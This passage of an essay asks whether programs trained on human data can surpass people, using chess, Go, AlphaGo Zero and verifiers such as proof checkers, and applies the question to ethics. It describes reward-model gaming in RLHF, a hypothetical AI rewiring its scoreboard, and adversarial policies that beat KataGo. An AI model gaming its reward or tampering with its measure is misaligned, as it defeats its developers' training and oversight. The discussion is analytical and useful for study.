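In the test of denoising, 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. Only about one expert in five knew any given fact, but the correct answer was still the most common one because the wrong answers were spread over many names, as the errors were in the ten-move position.

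Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so a vote may fail. Skill selection can still work if people write more about the subjects they know. Suppose nine people share a misconception and one specialist knows better. If each writes one sentence, nine of the ten sentences are wrong, and a model at low temperature repeats the misconception. If the specialist writes 20 sentences and the others still write one each, 20 of the 29 sentences are right, and the model gives the right answer. The proof that exact imitation cannot beat the best teacher does not apply here, because it assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply any example.

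In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. A setting α controlled how closely the experts kept to those areas when writing. If an expert was right about a fraction s of the facts in an area, they wrote down a fact from that area with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, an expert with s = 0.9 in one area and 0.1 in another was nine times as likely to write down a fact from the first, while at α = 0 they were equally likely to write down a fact from either. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

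Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know which town a person comes from, and another which country the town is in. A model trained on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each known in full by one expert, correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that needed two experts. Simple statistical shortcuts would have scored 20 per cent. The model got more than 60 per cent right when it wrote out the intermediate step, but this turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows each step.

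A model that generalizes in this way learns things that none of its teachers knew, though everything it learns follows from facts they supplied. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out skill discovery, which presumably means finding things that the teachers' combined knowledge does not contain.

### Voting on moral questions

In the broken promise example, 60 per cent of people called it wrong, 30 per cent called it permissible and 10 per cent said that keeping the promise would have been wrong. A model trained on these answers and run near a temperature of zero answers "wrong" every time. If the other 40 per cent misread the question or answered carelessly, this removes their mistakes. If the 60 per cent share a prejudice, the model is wrong more consistently than the people were, as in the position with the trap. The model also no longer gives the answers that the other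 40 per cent gave.

Skill selection might protect against this if people wrote most about the moral questions they judge best. People who know law or medicine plausibly write more about those subjects, but people may write most about the moral questions they feel strongly about, whether or not they judge them well. Even if a model copied only the best judges, it could still judge worse than they do if they reach their verdicts through long reasoning, as strong players find moves through calculation, and the model is trained only on the verdicts. Maia 1900 similarly plays worse than the players it copies.

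The definition of transcendence assumes, through its reward function r, that some answers are better than others. The low temperature has raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 100 per cent if the broken promise was wrong, but has cut it from 30 per cent to zero if the broken promise was permissible. The training data are the same in both cases. Without knowing which answer is correct, researchers could still catch some careless answers by asking the same people again a week later, but a second survey would not catch an error that people share and hold firmly. Zhang and colleagues could measure their chess models' improvement because they had Stockfish's evaluations and the results of 300 games for each model. To measure a similar improvement in a model of moral judgment, researchers would first have to settle which answers are correct.

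## Learning from wins, with human games and without them

In October 2015, the first version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none. It had learned from human moves and then from wins. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from wins and became much stronger. These two programs, and others that add search to human games, are evidence on whether a program that starts from human games can become better than any human.

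### From copying people to beating the copy

AlphaGo's network was trained on human positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, who are mostly strong amateurs. After about three weeks of training, its first choice matched the human move in 57.0 per cent of new positions, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result by another research group.

Small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, which matched 54.6, 55.4 and 55.9 per cent of human moves. Without search, the smallest network won 36 per cent of its games against the middle one, and the largest won 67 per cent. Strong amateurs usually play good moves, so a network that predicts their moves better also tends to play better.

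The second stage started with the network trained by imitation. In one day, the network played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat only the latest one.

The team later made the network slightly stronger by multiplying each training step by z − v(s) instead of by the result z alone, where v(s) is the value network's estimate for the position. If the estimate is 0.8, a win gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a loss gives −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. An unexpected loss therefore changes the network much more than an expected win does.

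After this stage, the network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitation network it had started from. That is a lead of at least 240 Elo points, or roughly one amateur dan rank. Since the two networks have the same structure, the improvement comes from the training on wins.

The new network also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network used no search. An earlier network from some of the same researchers, trained only on human moves, won 11 per cent. Training on wins does not explain the whole difference, because AlphaGo's own imitation network was already much better than the earlier one. In a separate tournament, the imitation network won 55 per cent of its games against a version of Pachi that ran 400,000 simulations per move.

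### What search and the value network added

The value network's training positions came from 30 million self-play games. The imitation network began each game, one random legal move followed, and the network trained on wins played the rest. From each game, the training data included only the position just after the random move and the final result. The value network therefore trained on a wider range of positions than the program would normally reach.

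During a game, AlphaGo's search averaged two evaluations of each new position. One was the value network's estimate. The other was the result of a rollout, in which a small, fast policy played both sides to the end of the game and the rules determined the winner. The fast policy matched only 24.2 per cent of human moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the full policy network took 3 milliseconds.

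Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move. Fan Hui's rating on the same scale was 2,908.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Imitation network and search, with the value network only | 2,177 |
| Imitation network and search, with rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Imitation network and search, with both | 2,890 |
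| The same, running on many machines | 3,140 |

Search with rollouts added about 900 points to the imitation network, although both policies in that version had learned only from human moves, not from results. Everything else came from the rules, which determined the legal moves and the winner of each rollout. This version was already well above Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, which was rated 1,929. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points and brought AlphaGo on a single machine close to Fan Hui's level.

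AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained to imitate human moves, even though the network trained on wins was stronger. AlphaGo played better this way. The team writes that this is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins favours the single best move.

The search bonus shows why variety helps. It is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy gives a move and N is the number of times the search has visited it. Suppose moves A and C look equally good so far. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and C 0.1, the search visits A six times before trying C. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, it visits A 98 times first. A policy that is nearly always right can therefore delay the search from finding a better move in the positions where the policy is wrong.

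By contrast, AlphaGo played better when its value network learned from games by the network trained on wins than from games by the imitation network. It was therefore better to learn which moves to examine from human moves and who was winning from the results of stronger play.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns without human games

AlphaGo Zero uses one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random. To choose each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network and converts the number of visits to each candidate move into a new set of probabilities, π.

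Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The search visits them 80, 240 and 1,280 times, because C keeps leading to positions with high values. The search probabilities π are then 5, 15 and 80 per cent. For the first 30 moves of the game, the program picks each move with these probabilities, and after that it always plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position becomes a training example with two targets, π for the move probabilities and z for the value.

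Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. If v is 0.4, the term is 0.36 after a win and 1.96 after a loss. Over many similar positions, the error is lowest when v equals the average result.

The second term is the imitation loss with the search in place of the human player. The dot stands for multiplying each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adding up the results. In the example, this gives

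−[0.05 log 0.6 + 0.15 log 0.3 + 0.8 log 0.1] = 2.05.

The term falls to 0.61 when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and it cannot go lower for this position.

In the last term, θ is the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and the constant c is 0.0001. This small penalty on large weights discourages the network from memorising particular games.

After training, the next search starts with C at close to 80 per cent instead of 10, so it can spend more of its simulations on the replies to C. If one of those replies refutes C, C's average value falls, the search shifts its visits to other moves, and the network learns to give C a lower probability. The search thus improves the policy, and the improved policy makes the next search more effective. Training on the results of finished games keeps the value estimates tied to who wins.

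AlphaGo Zero has no human policy to suggest varied moves, so it uses random noise. In each position where it has to move, a quarter of the starting probability comes from noise, so the search may try any legal move. Silver and colleagues had each new version of the network play 400 games against the best version so far. The new version replaced the best one in producing training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

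To save time, the program resigned games when it estimated that it was clearly losing. The estimate, rather than the rules, then decided the result, so the team needed to know how often it was wrong. They turned resignation off in a tenth of the games and let the program play to the end. They then set the resignation threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5 per cent of the games it resigned.

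The human knowledge given to AlphaGo Zero concerned the rules and the board. The program had the legal moves, the effect of each move and the scoring rule, and its network's design reflected the board's grid and symmetry. The team used Tromp and Taylor's scoring rules because the usual human methods do not give a definite score until the players have settled the boundaries of their territory.

In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred some that were previously unknown. Human players learn about ladders, a capturing pattern, early on, but the program learned about them only much later in training.

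### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than the first AlphaGo, so its strength could not all be due to self-play. To separate the two effects, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict both moves and winners, as AlphaGo Zero did, but from the human games on KGS. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

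| | Trained on human games | Trained on self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves matched | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, while AlphaGo Zero, trained by self-play, was better at predicting the winners of their games. (The paper's text has the result for winners reversed, but this is what the prediction errors in its table show.) AlphaGo Zero had therefore learned something about human games that the other network had not learned from the players' own moves and results.

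The human-trained player was stronger at first because AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. Within 24 hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero was beating it. The human-trained player had learned from both the moves and the recorded results of human games, but it did not have new games produced by its own improving play.

The comparison is a limited test of what human games can teach, because the KGS players were strong amateurs. The result might have been closer with a large enough collection of professional games, but such collections are small. Jacob and colleagues trained a Go network on about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014. AlphaGo Zero played that many games in a little over an hour, at the average rate of its first run.

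### A hundred games to none

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, with two hours of thinking time for each player, and won them all. AlphaGo Lee was the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 spread over many machines.

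The team then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it played 29 million games in that time. Silver and colleagues report these ratings from a tournament that allowed five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Used at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Used at the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui | Used at the start | 3,144 |
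| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

Part of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee comes from its network design. When the team trained old and new designs on the same games, a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. The 100–0 result therefore does not measure how much starting from human games weakened AlphaGo Lee.

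The last row shows how much of a search's skill a network can learn. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network rated above Fan Hui's 2,908 but 2,130 points below the full program, even though it was trained to match the search's choices. Like Maia 1900, the network plays worse than a teacher that looks ahead.

### AlphaZero and chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to chess under the name AlphaZero. Chess games are often drawn, so z could now be +1, 0 or −1, and the value estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning. The loss function stayed the same. The program also no longer tested each new network against the best earlier one, but kept updating a single network.

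AlphaZero passed Stockfish in rating after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to produce its training games. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to a few promising moves.

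VentureBeat reports a later match, with three hours per game, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 57 per cent. The margin was smaller than in the first match, but this match had ten times as many games.

Self-play also confirmed some human knowledge. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but it discovered the twelve most common human openings and played each frequently during training. Silver and colleagues had it play 100 games against Stockfish from each opening, and it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24 of the 1,200 games.

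### Human games as a starting point

Silver and Hassabis (2017) say AlphaGo Zero is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This explanation fits programs that only imitate, but it fits AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master less well, since both started from human games and went on to beat the best human players.

AlphaGo Lee learned its first policy from human moves, as AlphaGo Fan had. But its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. The team repeated this several times, each time using a stronger program to produce the games for the next value network. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, and used human games only to set its network's starting weights. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

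AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master had started from human games, and it also used rollouts and hand-designed board features, while AlphaGo Zero used none of these. Starting from human games may have done lasting harm, for example by steering Master towards familiar styles of play, but the match does not show which of these differences mattered.

Human games therefore do not limit a program that goes on to learn from wins. If an early network gives move A a higher probability than move C because people play A more often, the search can still try C, and training can raise C's probability if it leads to wins. A program that only imitates human moves does not get this correction.

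### Adding a small search to Maia

Jacob and colleagues tested the effect of search on an imitator, with no further training. They added a search of 50 simulations per move to Maia 1900 and to a Go network they had trained on professional games. The policy came from human moves and the value from the results of human games, so these programs used only human games and the rules.

The researchers varied a constant, c, that multiplies the search bonus. A large c keeps the search close to the moves that people are likely to play, while a small c makes it follow its own estimates of who is winning. The table gives the share of human moves that each version matched and its score in 1,000 games against the same network without search, counting draws as half a win.

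| Setting | Chess: moves matched | Chess: score | Go: moves matched | Go: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At c = 1, Maia with search scored 92.2 per cent against plain Maia and also predicted human moves slightly better. Strong players calculate, so a program that calculates a little can predict some of their moves that a plain network misses. The gain in prediction rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 in the slowest games tested, where people have more time to think. At c = 0.5, the program played even better but less like a person, because the search found good moves that the players had missed.

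This seems to conflict with McIlroy-Young and colleagues' finding that a search of ten simulations made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Different settings probably explain the conflict, since the searches that improved prediction stayed close to the human policy. The players' level also matters. For Maia 1100, the best setting raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and c = 1 lowered it from 51.1 to 49.5 per cent.

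A score of 92.2 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 430 Elo points over plain Maia 1900. But plain Maia 1900 plays hundreds of points below the people it copies, so much of this lead may only bring the program up to their level. Jacob and colleagues did not test the program against people, and they used a small search of 50 simulations, so the experiment does not show whether human games and a larger search would be enough to beat the best players.

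A chess network called Deus X offers some evidence that they would. Its developer, Albert Silver (not the David Silver who led the AlphaGo team), entered it in the 2018 Top Chess Engine Championship, where it ran on Leela's search. According to the organisers' statement in Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins the gold medal in TCEC Div 4*, Deus X had learned from millions of human games. It finished second of eight in the lowest division, with 18.5 points out of 28. The self-play version of Leela scored 20, and Wasp, a conventional engine, scored 18. Wasp ran on powerful hardware, and by 2018 conventional engines on such hardware were far stronger than any human player.

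The tournament result is well documented, but the network's training data is less so. In the forum discussion *Deus X Neural Network Progress*, the project's developer told Summers (2019) that the two versions entered in the championship had used only human games, and that later ones added games by engines. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Deus X* describes the training games more loosely, as coming from "other strong chess playing entities". If the developer's account is right, human games and a strong search were enough to produce superhuman chess without self-play.

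### Four ingredients

Whether human data can lead to superhuman play depends on what a program has besides the human moves. The table separates four ingredients. "New games" means games the program played to learn from, not rollouts it discarded after choosing a move.

| Program | Human moves | Results of human games | Search using the rules | New games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitation network alone | Yes | No | No | No |
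| The same network with search and rollouts | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maia 1900 with 50 simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The human-trained rival of AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A Go program trained only on human moves was rated 1,517, almost 1,400 points below Fan Hui. Adding search raised its rating to 2,416, still well below his. The human-trained program compared with AlphaGo Zero also learned from recorded results and had a better network. It was still probably weaker than AlphaGo Lee, since AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours but took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo Lee, had both learned from new games.

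Recorded results can in principle show that a rare human move is better than a popular one. In the invented position from the first section, only 10 per cent of people play C, but it wins 70 per cent of the time. A program that learns from the results as well as the moves could discover this without playing any games of its own.

One difficulty is that most middle-game positions occur only once in a collection, so the program has to estimate the value of C from games that only look similar. When the first AlphaGo's value network trained on human games, it memorised the results instead of generalising to new positions. The other difficulty is that the people who choose C may be better players. If so, C's 70 per cent partly reflects their skill, and a weaker player who copied the move would win less often.

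New games avoid both problems. The program can play from a position as often as needed. The same network plays both sides, so C cannot look good merely because stronger players choose it. The program can also try moves that nobody in the collection played and learn from the results.

A collection of moral judgments supplies only the first ingredient. Even if it recorded what happened after each broken promise, it would not contain results like those in game records, because someone would have to decide which outcomes counted as wins. A program that searched through the possible consequences of breaking a promise, or simulated a million new cases, would still need a way to score each outcome. Even AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human moves, needed the rule that scored its games.

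## What a win condition supplies and what it leaves open

The rule that scored AlphaGo Zero's games had five properties, and checkmate has them too:

1. The result does not depend on anyone's opinion.
2. A computer can work it out cheaply.
3. It covers positions that no human has met.
4. The learner cannot alter it.
5. It is the goal itself, not a stand-in for the goal.

Anything that played the same part in ethics would need all five, or a good substitute for any it lacked.

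### How each property helps a learner

Because the result of a game does not depend on opinion, training on wins can go against what most people believe. In the invented position, 60 per cent of players choose move A, but move C wins more often, and it would still do so if 90 per cent chose A.

Fast scoring matters because each game yields only one result, so a program needs a great many games. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A referee who needed ten minutes to decide each game and worked 2,000 hours a year would have taken about 400 years to decide them all.

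Self-play also soon reaches positions that people don't know. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences that were new to professionals, and the rules still determined who won those games. A list of expert verdicts on familiar positions would not have covered the new sequences.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian, who writes about AI, imagines a program rewarded according to the score in a basketball game. A reasonably intelligent program would learn to play basketball, but a superintelligent one would learn that the score is only a current in the scoreboard and rewire it to show 9,999. A Go program, however, can only place a stone or pass, so it has to play well to get a better result. The games that AlphaGo Zero resigned in training were a partial exception, because its own estimate of its chances of winning decided them.

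A count of captured stones has the first four properties: it requires no opinion, takes almost no computation, applies to any position, and the program cannot change how the stones are counted. But capturing stones is not the goal. Captures often help a player win, but strong players sometimes give up stones to gain territory elsewhere. Rewarding a program for captures would not have encouraged it to learn this trade.

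### A proof checker and a reward model

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct without relying on the opinion of whoever gave it. Win conditions and proof checkers are both examples. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

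Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, because anyone who doubted the proof could run the checker. The problem had been open for 167 years, and the certification came a day after the release. The checker also works on arguments that no human has read. Unlike the rules of a game, which give every finished game a result, the checker leaves the question open when a proof fails, because the statement may still have a valid proof.

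People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what Riemann conjectured and check that the proof doesn't add assumptions of its own. Both jobs are small compared with reading 17 million lines. The certificate is the goal itself for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to understand why, and a computer can check a proof without anyone understanding it.

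In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict human approval, then use its predictions as the score in further training. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, imagines training AlphaGo this way in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). People would look at two Go positions and choose the one they like better. A neural network would learn to predict these choices from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the Go program would then train to reach positions that the network scores highly.

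Karpathy gives two reasons why the program would not have become very good. The first is that people's impressions of a position can be wrong. If most people prefer the look of the board after move A, the reward model scores A highest and the program learns to play it, winning 45 per cent of its games instead of the 70 per cent it could win with move C. A million games of self-play would not correct this, because the reward model would score those games too.

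He considers the other reason much worse. Training would soon lead to strange positions that were unlike any the people had compared but that the reward model happened to score very highly. Language models can likewise start to answer questions with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it as excellent. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but further training then produces others. Karpathy says that they therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero was still improving after weeks of training on wins.

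Karpathy calls the reward in Go "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game". A learner can game a measure only where the measure differs from the goal. An approval score can be gamed because a ridiculous answer can score highly and still be bad, whereas checkmate wins the game however ridiculous it looks.

| | Checkmate | Lean's proof checker | Reward model for Go positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of opinion | Yes | Yes, once people accept the formal statement | No |
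| Cheap to compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers new cases | Yes | Yes, but a failed proof settles nothing | It gives a score, which may be meaningless |
| Learner cannot alter it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the learner can exploit its errors |
| The goal itself | Yes, for a player who wants to win | Yes, for someone who wants to know if the theorem is true | No |

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

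An August 2026 experiment shows what can happen when a measure is accurate but not the goal. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a strong Leela project network that was built on Chessformer (2026) and played without search. They trained one copy for 2,000 steps on the solutions to Lichess puzzles, which are positions where the player must find a winning line. Other copies trained for the same number of steps by playing against themselves, using slightly different methods. The researchers then tested every version on 100,000 puzzles that the puzzle-trained copy had not seen, on a separate set of 20,000 hard puzzles, and in games.

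| Extra training | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 60.01% | |
| Self-play, version with the highest rating | 94.72% | 62.21% | +17 |
| Self-play, version that solved the most puzzles | 94.90% | 62.30% | −6 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | 67.95% | −258 |

The margins of error on the Elo changes are eight or nine points, so the playing strength of the two self-play versions changed only slightly, if at all. The puzzle-trained copy made by far the largest gains on puzzles but became a much weaker player. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. The researchers pushed another version very hard to keep trying all the legal moves. It still solved 83 per cent of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

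Puzzle accuracy doesn't depend on opinion, since the solutions do win. It also takes little compute to measure, and the puzzles in the test were new. Someone who had looked only at puzzle accuracy would have concluded that the puzzle-trained copy was the best player.

Miłosz and colleagues blame the choice of training positions, which came from a fixed outside collection of puzzles instead of the copy's own play. Every puzzle has a winning line, but most positions in a game don't, so the copy presumably got little practice in choosing a quiet move when there was nothing to win. A set of moral cases with agreed answers might mislead in the same way. Such cases are unusual too, and a model could get better at them while getting worse at the ordinary decisions that nobody thinks to test.

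### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

A program can have a perfect win condition and still learn to play some positions very badly. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Their best adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

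Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to build a large group of stones in a ring and then leave the group undefended until it was lost. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

An earlier adversary exploited the scoring rule. It scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled and kept one small corner for itself. Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over. The adversary passed too, and the board was scored as it stood under Tromp and Taylor's rules, which KataGo had also trained under. With the adversary's stones still there, KataGo got no points for the empty space around them, and it lost 99.9 per cent of these games. Most players would have said that KataGo was winning, but the result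 did not depend on their judgment.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions with the ring to its training, and the improved program no longer lost to the original adversary. However, a new adversary beat it in 91 per cent of games by tricking it into giving away two stones for no reason. The second defence was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the final program, then won 81 per cent of its games. The third was a Go program with a different type of neural network, which also fell for the ring.

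The rules scored every one of these games correctly, and the adversaries learned from the same rules, so the losses don't reveal a fault in the win condition. KataGo trained to maximise its expected result, E[z], against copies of itself, while the adversaries trained to maximise theirs against KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training evidently stops short of this. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program gains little from exploring unusual positions when its only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does. A verifier can correct mistakes only in the cases that come up during training. A model trained on a reliable test of right and wrong could therefore still have weaknesses that a child would notice.

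### Whether to play to win

The win condition also leaves open whether a player should be trying to win. Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that for someone trying to win at chess, a good move is one that makes winning more likely. But a bad move by that standard could be a blunder, a way to keep the game interesting, a kindness to a child or part of a plan to hustle an opponent, and a chess engine would score it the same in each case. A father who deliberately leaves his queen where his six-year-old can take it may have done the right thing, even though it is a terrible chess move.

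Christian describes an experiment in which two programs played the video game Pong and were rewarded for novelty instead of winning. A lost point sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times, so they ended up cooperating to produce very long rallies. The rules still determined who won each point, but winning did not affect how the programs learned to play.

### From games to ethics

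Christian raised the problem for ethics in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the chapter on imitation covers AlphaGo Zero and then turns to morals, where people may not be the best authorities to copy. In the guide's paraphrase, Christian argues that imitation can give a system its start but needs refining to handle moral judgments, which have no clear external measure of success.

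In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a similar difficulty with cars that learn from human drivers. The manufacturer has to identify the bad drivers and leave them out of the data, but if it had a formal model of good driving, it would already have solved the problem. It could leave out drivers who behave very differently from the rest, but some of them may be unusually good, like the 10 per cent of players who correctly choose C.

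Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, focused on a different part of AlphaGo Zero, the search that repeatedly improves the policy. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggests that "think longer" might serve the same function as the search. If a system started with nearly the right aims, more thinking might make it both smarter and better. In AlphaGo Zero, though, the results of finished games corrected the program when its search had misjudged a position, and longer thinking does not provide such a correction.

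Another candidate is satisfying human preferences, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed as the aim for AI systems. People's behaviour is evidence of what they prefer, so this aim is at least partly measurable. Sparks replies that majorities have at times preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their race or gender. He argues that showing an action satisfies a preference therefore doesn't show that it is good.

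The same reply can be made to any measurable aim. If someone proposes total happiness as the win condition for ethics, others can ask, "Yes, but is it good to maximise that?" A chess player who wants to win has no need to ask whether giving checkmate is good. Some philosophers answer that being able to ask this about happiness shows only that "good" and "total happiness" differ in meaning. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. On this view, goodness might still turn out to be something measurable, but someone would have to show that it is.

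### Three ways a verifier could be missing

If ethics has no verifier, the reason could be that there are no moral facts to check, that moral facts exist but people have no access to them, or that the correct answer is whatever an ideal procedure would yield and nobody can run that procedure. These possibilities correspond to different views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are about.

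Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and many deny that there is any independent fact for it to match. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are attempts to state facts, but that the facts don't exist. On either view, a verifier would have nothing to check, just as there is no winner when two people place Go stones to make a pretty pattern. A model that predicts human judgments could still be inconsistent or have attitudes its users dislike, but no better measurement would show that most people were mistaken about promises.

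Relativism has different consequences from these views, though it is often grouped with them. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (Waldner, 2025) describes a version in which moral values mainly mark who belongs to a group. If "wrong" just means "against the standards of my community", then whether an act is wrong is a fact that a good survey could check. The result depends on opinion because the goal itself consists of opinions. For this kind of relativist, a model that perfectly predicts its community's standards has made no moral mistakes, just as Maia, judged as a predictor, makes no mistake when it predicts that a 1100-rated player will push the pawn to b6.

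Realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. This does not by itself put the facts out of reach, since many realists think that people can discover them by reasoning or from experience. A verifier is missing only if access fails as well. Waldner shows how it could fail with the formula

M̃ = W M*,

where M* is a full description of the morally important features of a situation, M̃ is what human judgment registers, and W compresses many features into a few. Suppose that M* lists the harm and the unfairness of an act separately, while people register only the total. An act with harm 3 and unfairness 1 and another with harm 1 and unfairness 3 both come out as 4. If harm matters much more than unfairness, the first act is worse, but no quantity of human judgments would reveal it.

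Evolutionary debunking arguments give another reason to doubt that people have access to moral facts. They start from the claim that evolution favored certain moral judgments because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were accurate. If moral facts are independent of that history, our judgments would match them only by luck. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments make it harder even to state what an AI system's values should be aligned with. It is as if a referee scored every game correctly but locked the results in a safe. A program might become better than every human player, but it could not learn from those results, and nobody could tell that it had improved.

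The remaining possibility fits constructivism, on which moral truths are the outcome of a suitable procedure rather than something that exists beforehand. The procedure might be an agreement between everyone affected, all fully informed and reasoning without mistakes. Nobody can carry this out. Go has the same problem, because the best move is the one that a complete search would find, and no computer can search 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves. Go programs use partial searches instead, and programmers can test whether a longer search is an improvement by having the programs play games and counting the wins. A panel of citizens could likewise spend a week on a moral question instead of a day. The extra time might bring their answer closer to the ideal one or make them more confident in a prejudice they share, and they have no similar test to find out which.

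## Whether acting, or morality, has a built-in aim as chess has checkmate

Someone who moves chess pieces by the rules but doesn't try to checkmate the opponent isn't really playing chess. Philosophers called constitutivists think that acting has a built-in aim of this kind too. On their view, anyone who does something on purpose has this aim, whatever else they want, and it sets a standard for how good their action is. This is the most literal proposal for a win condition in ethics.

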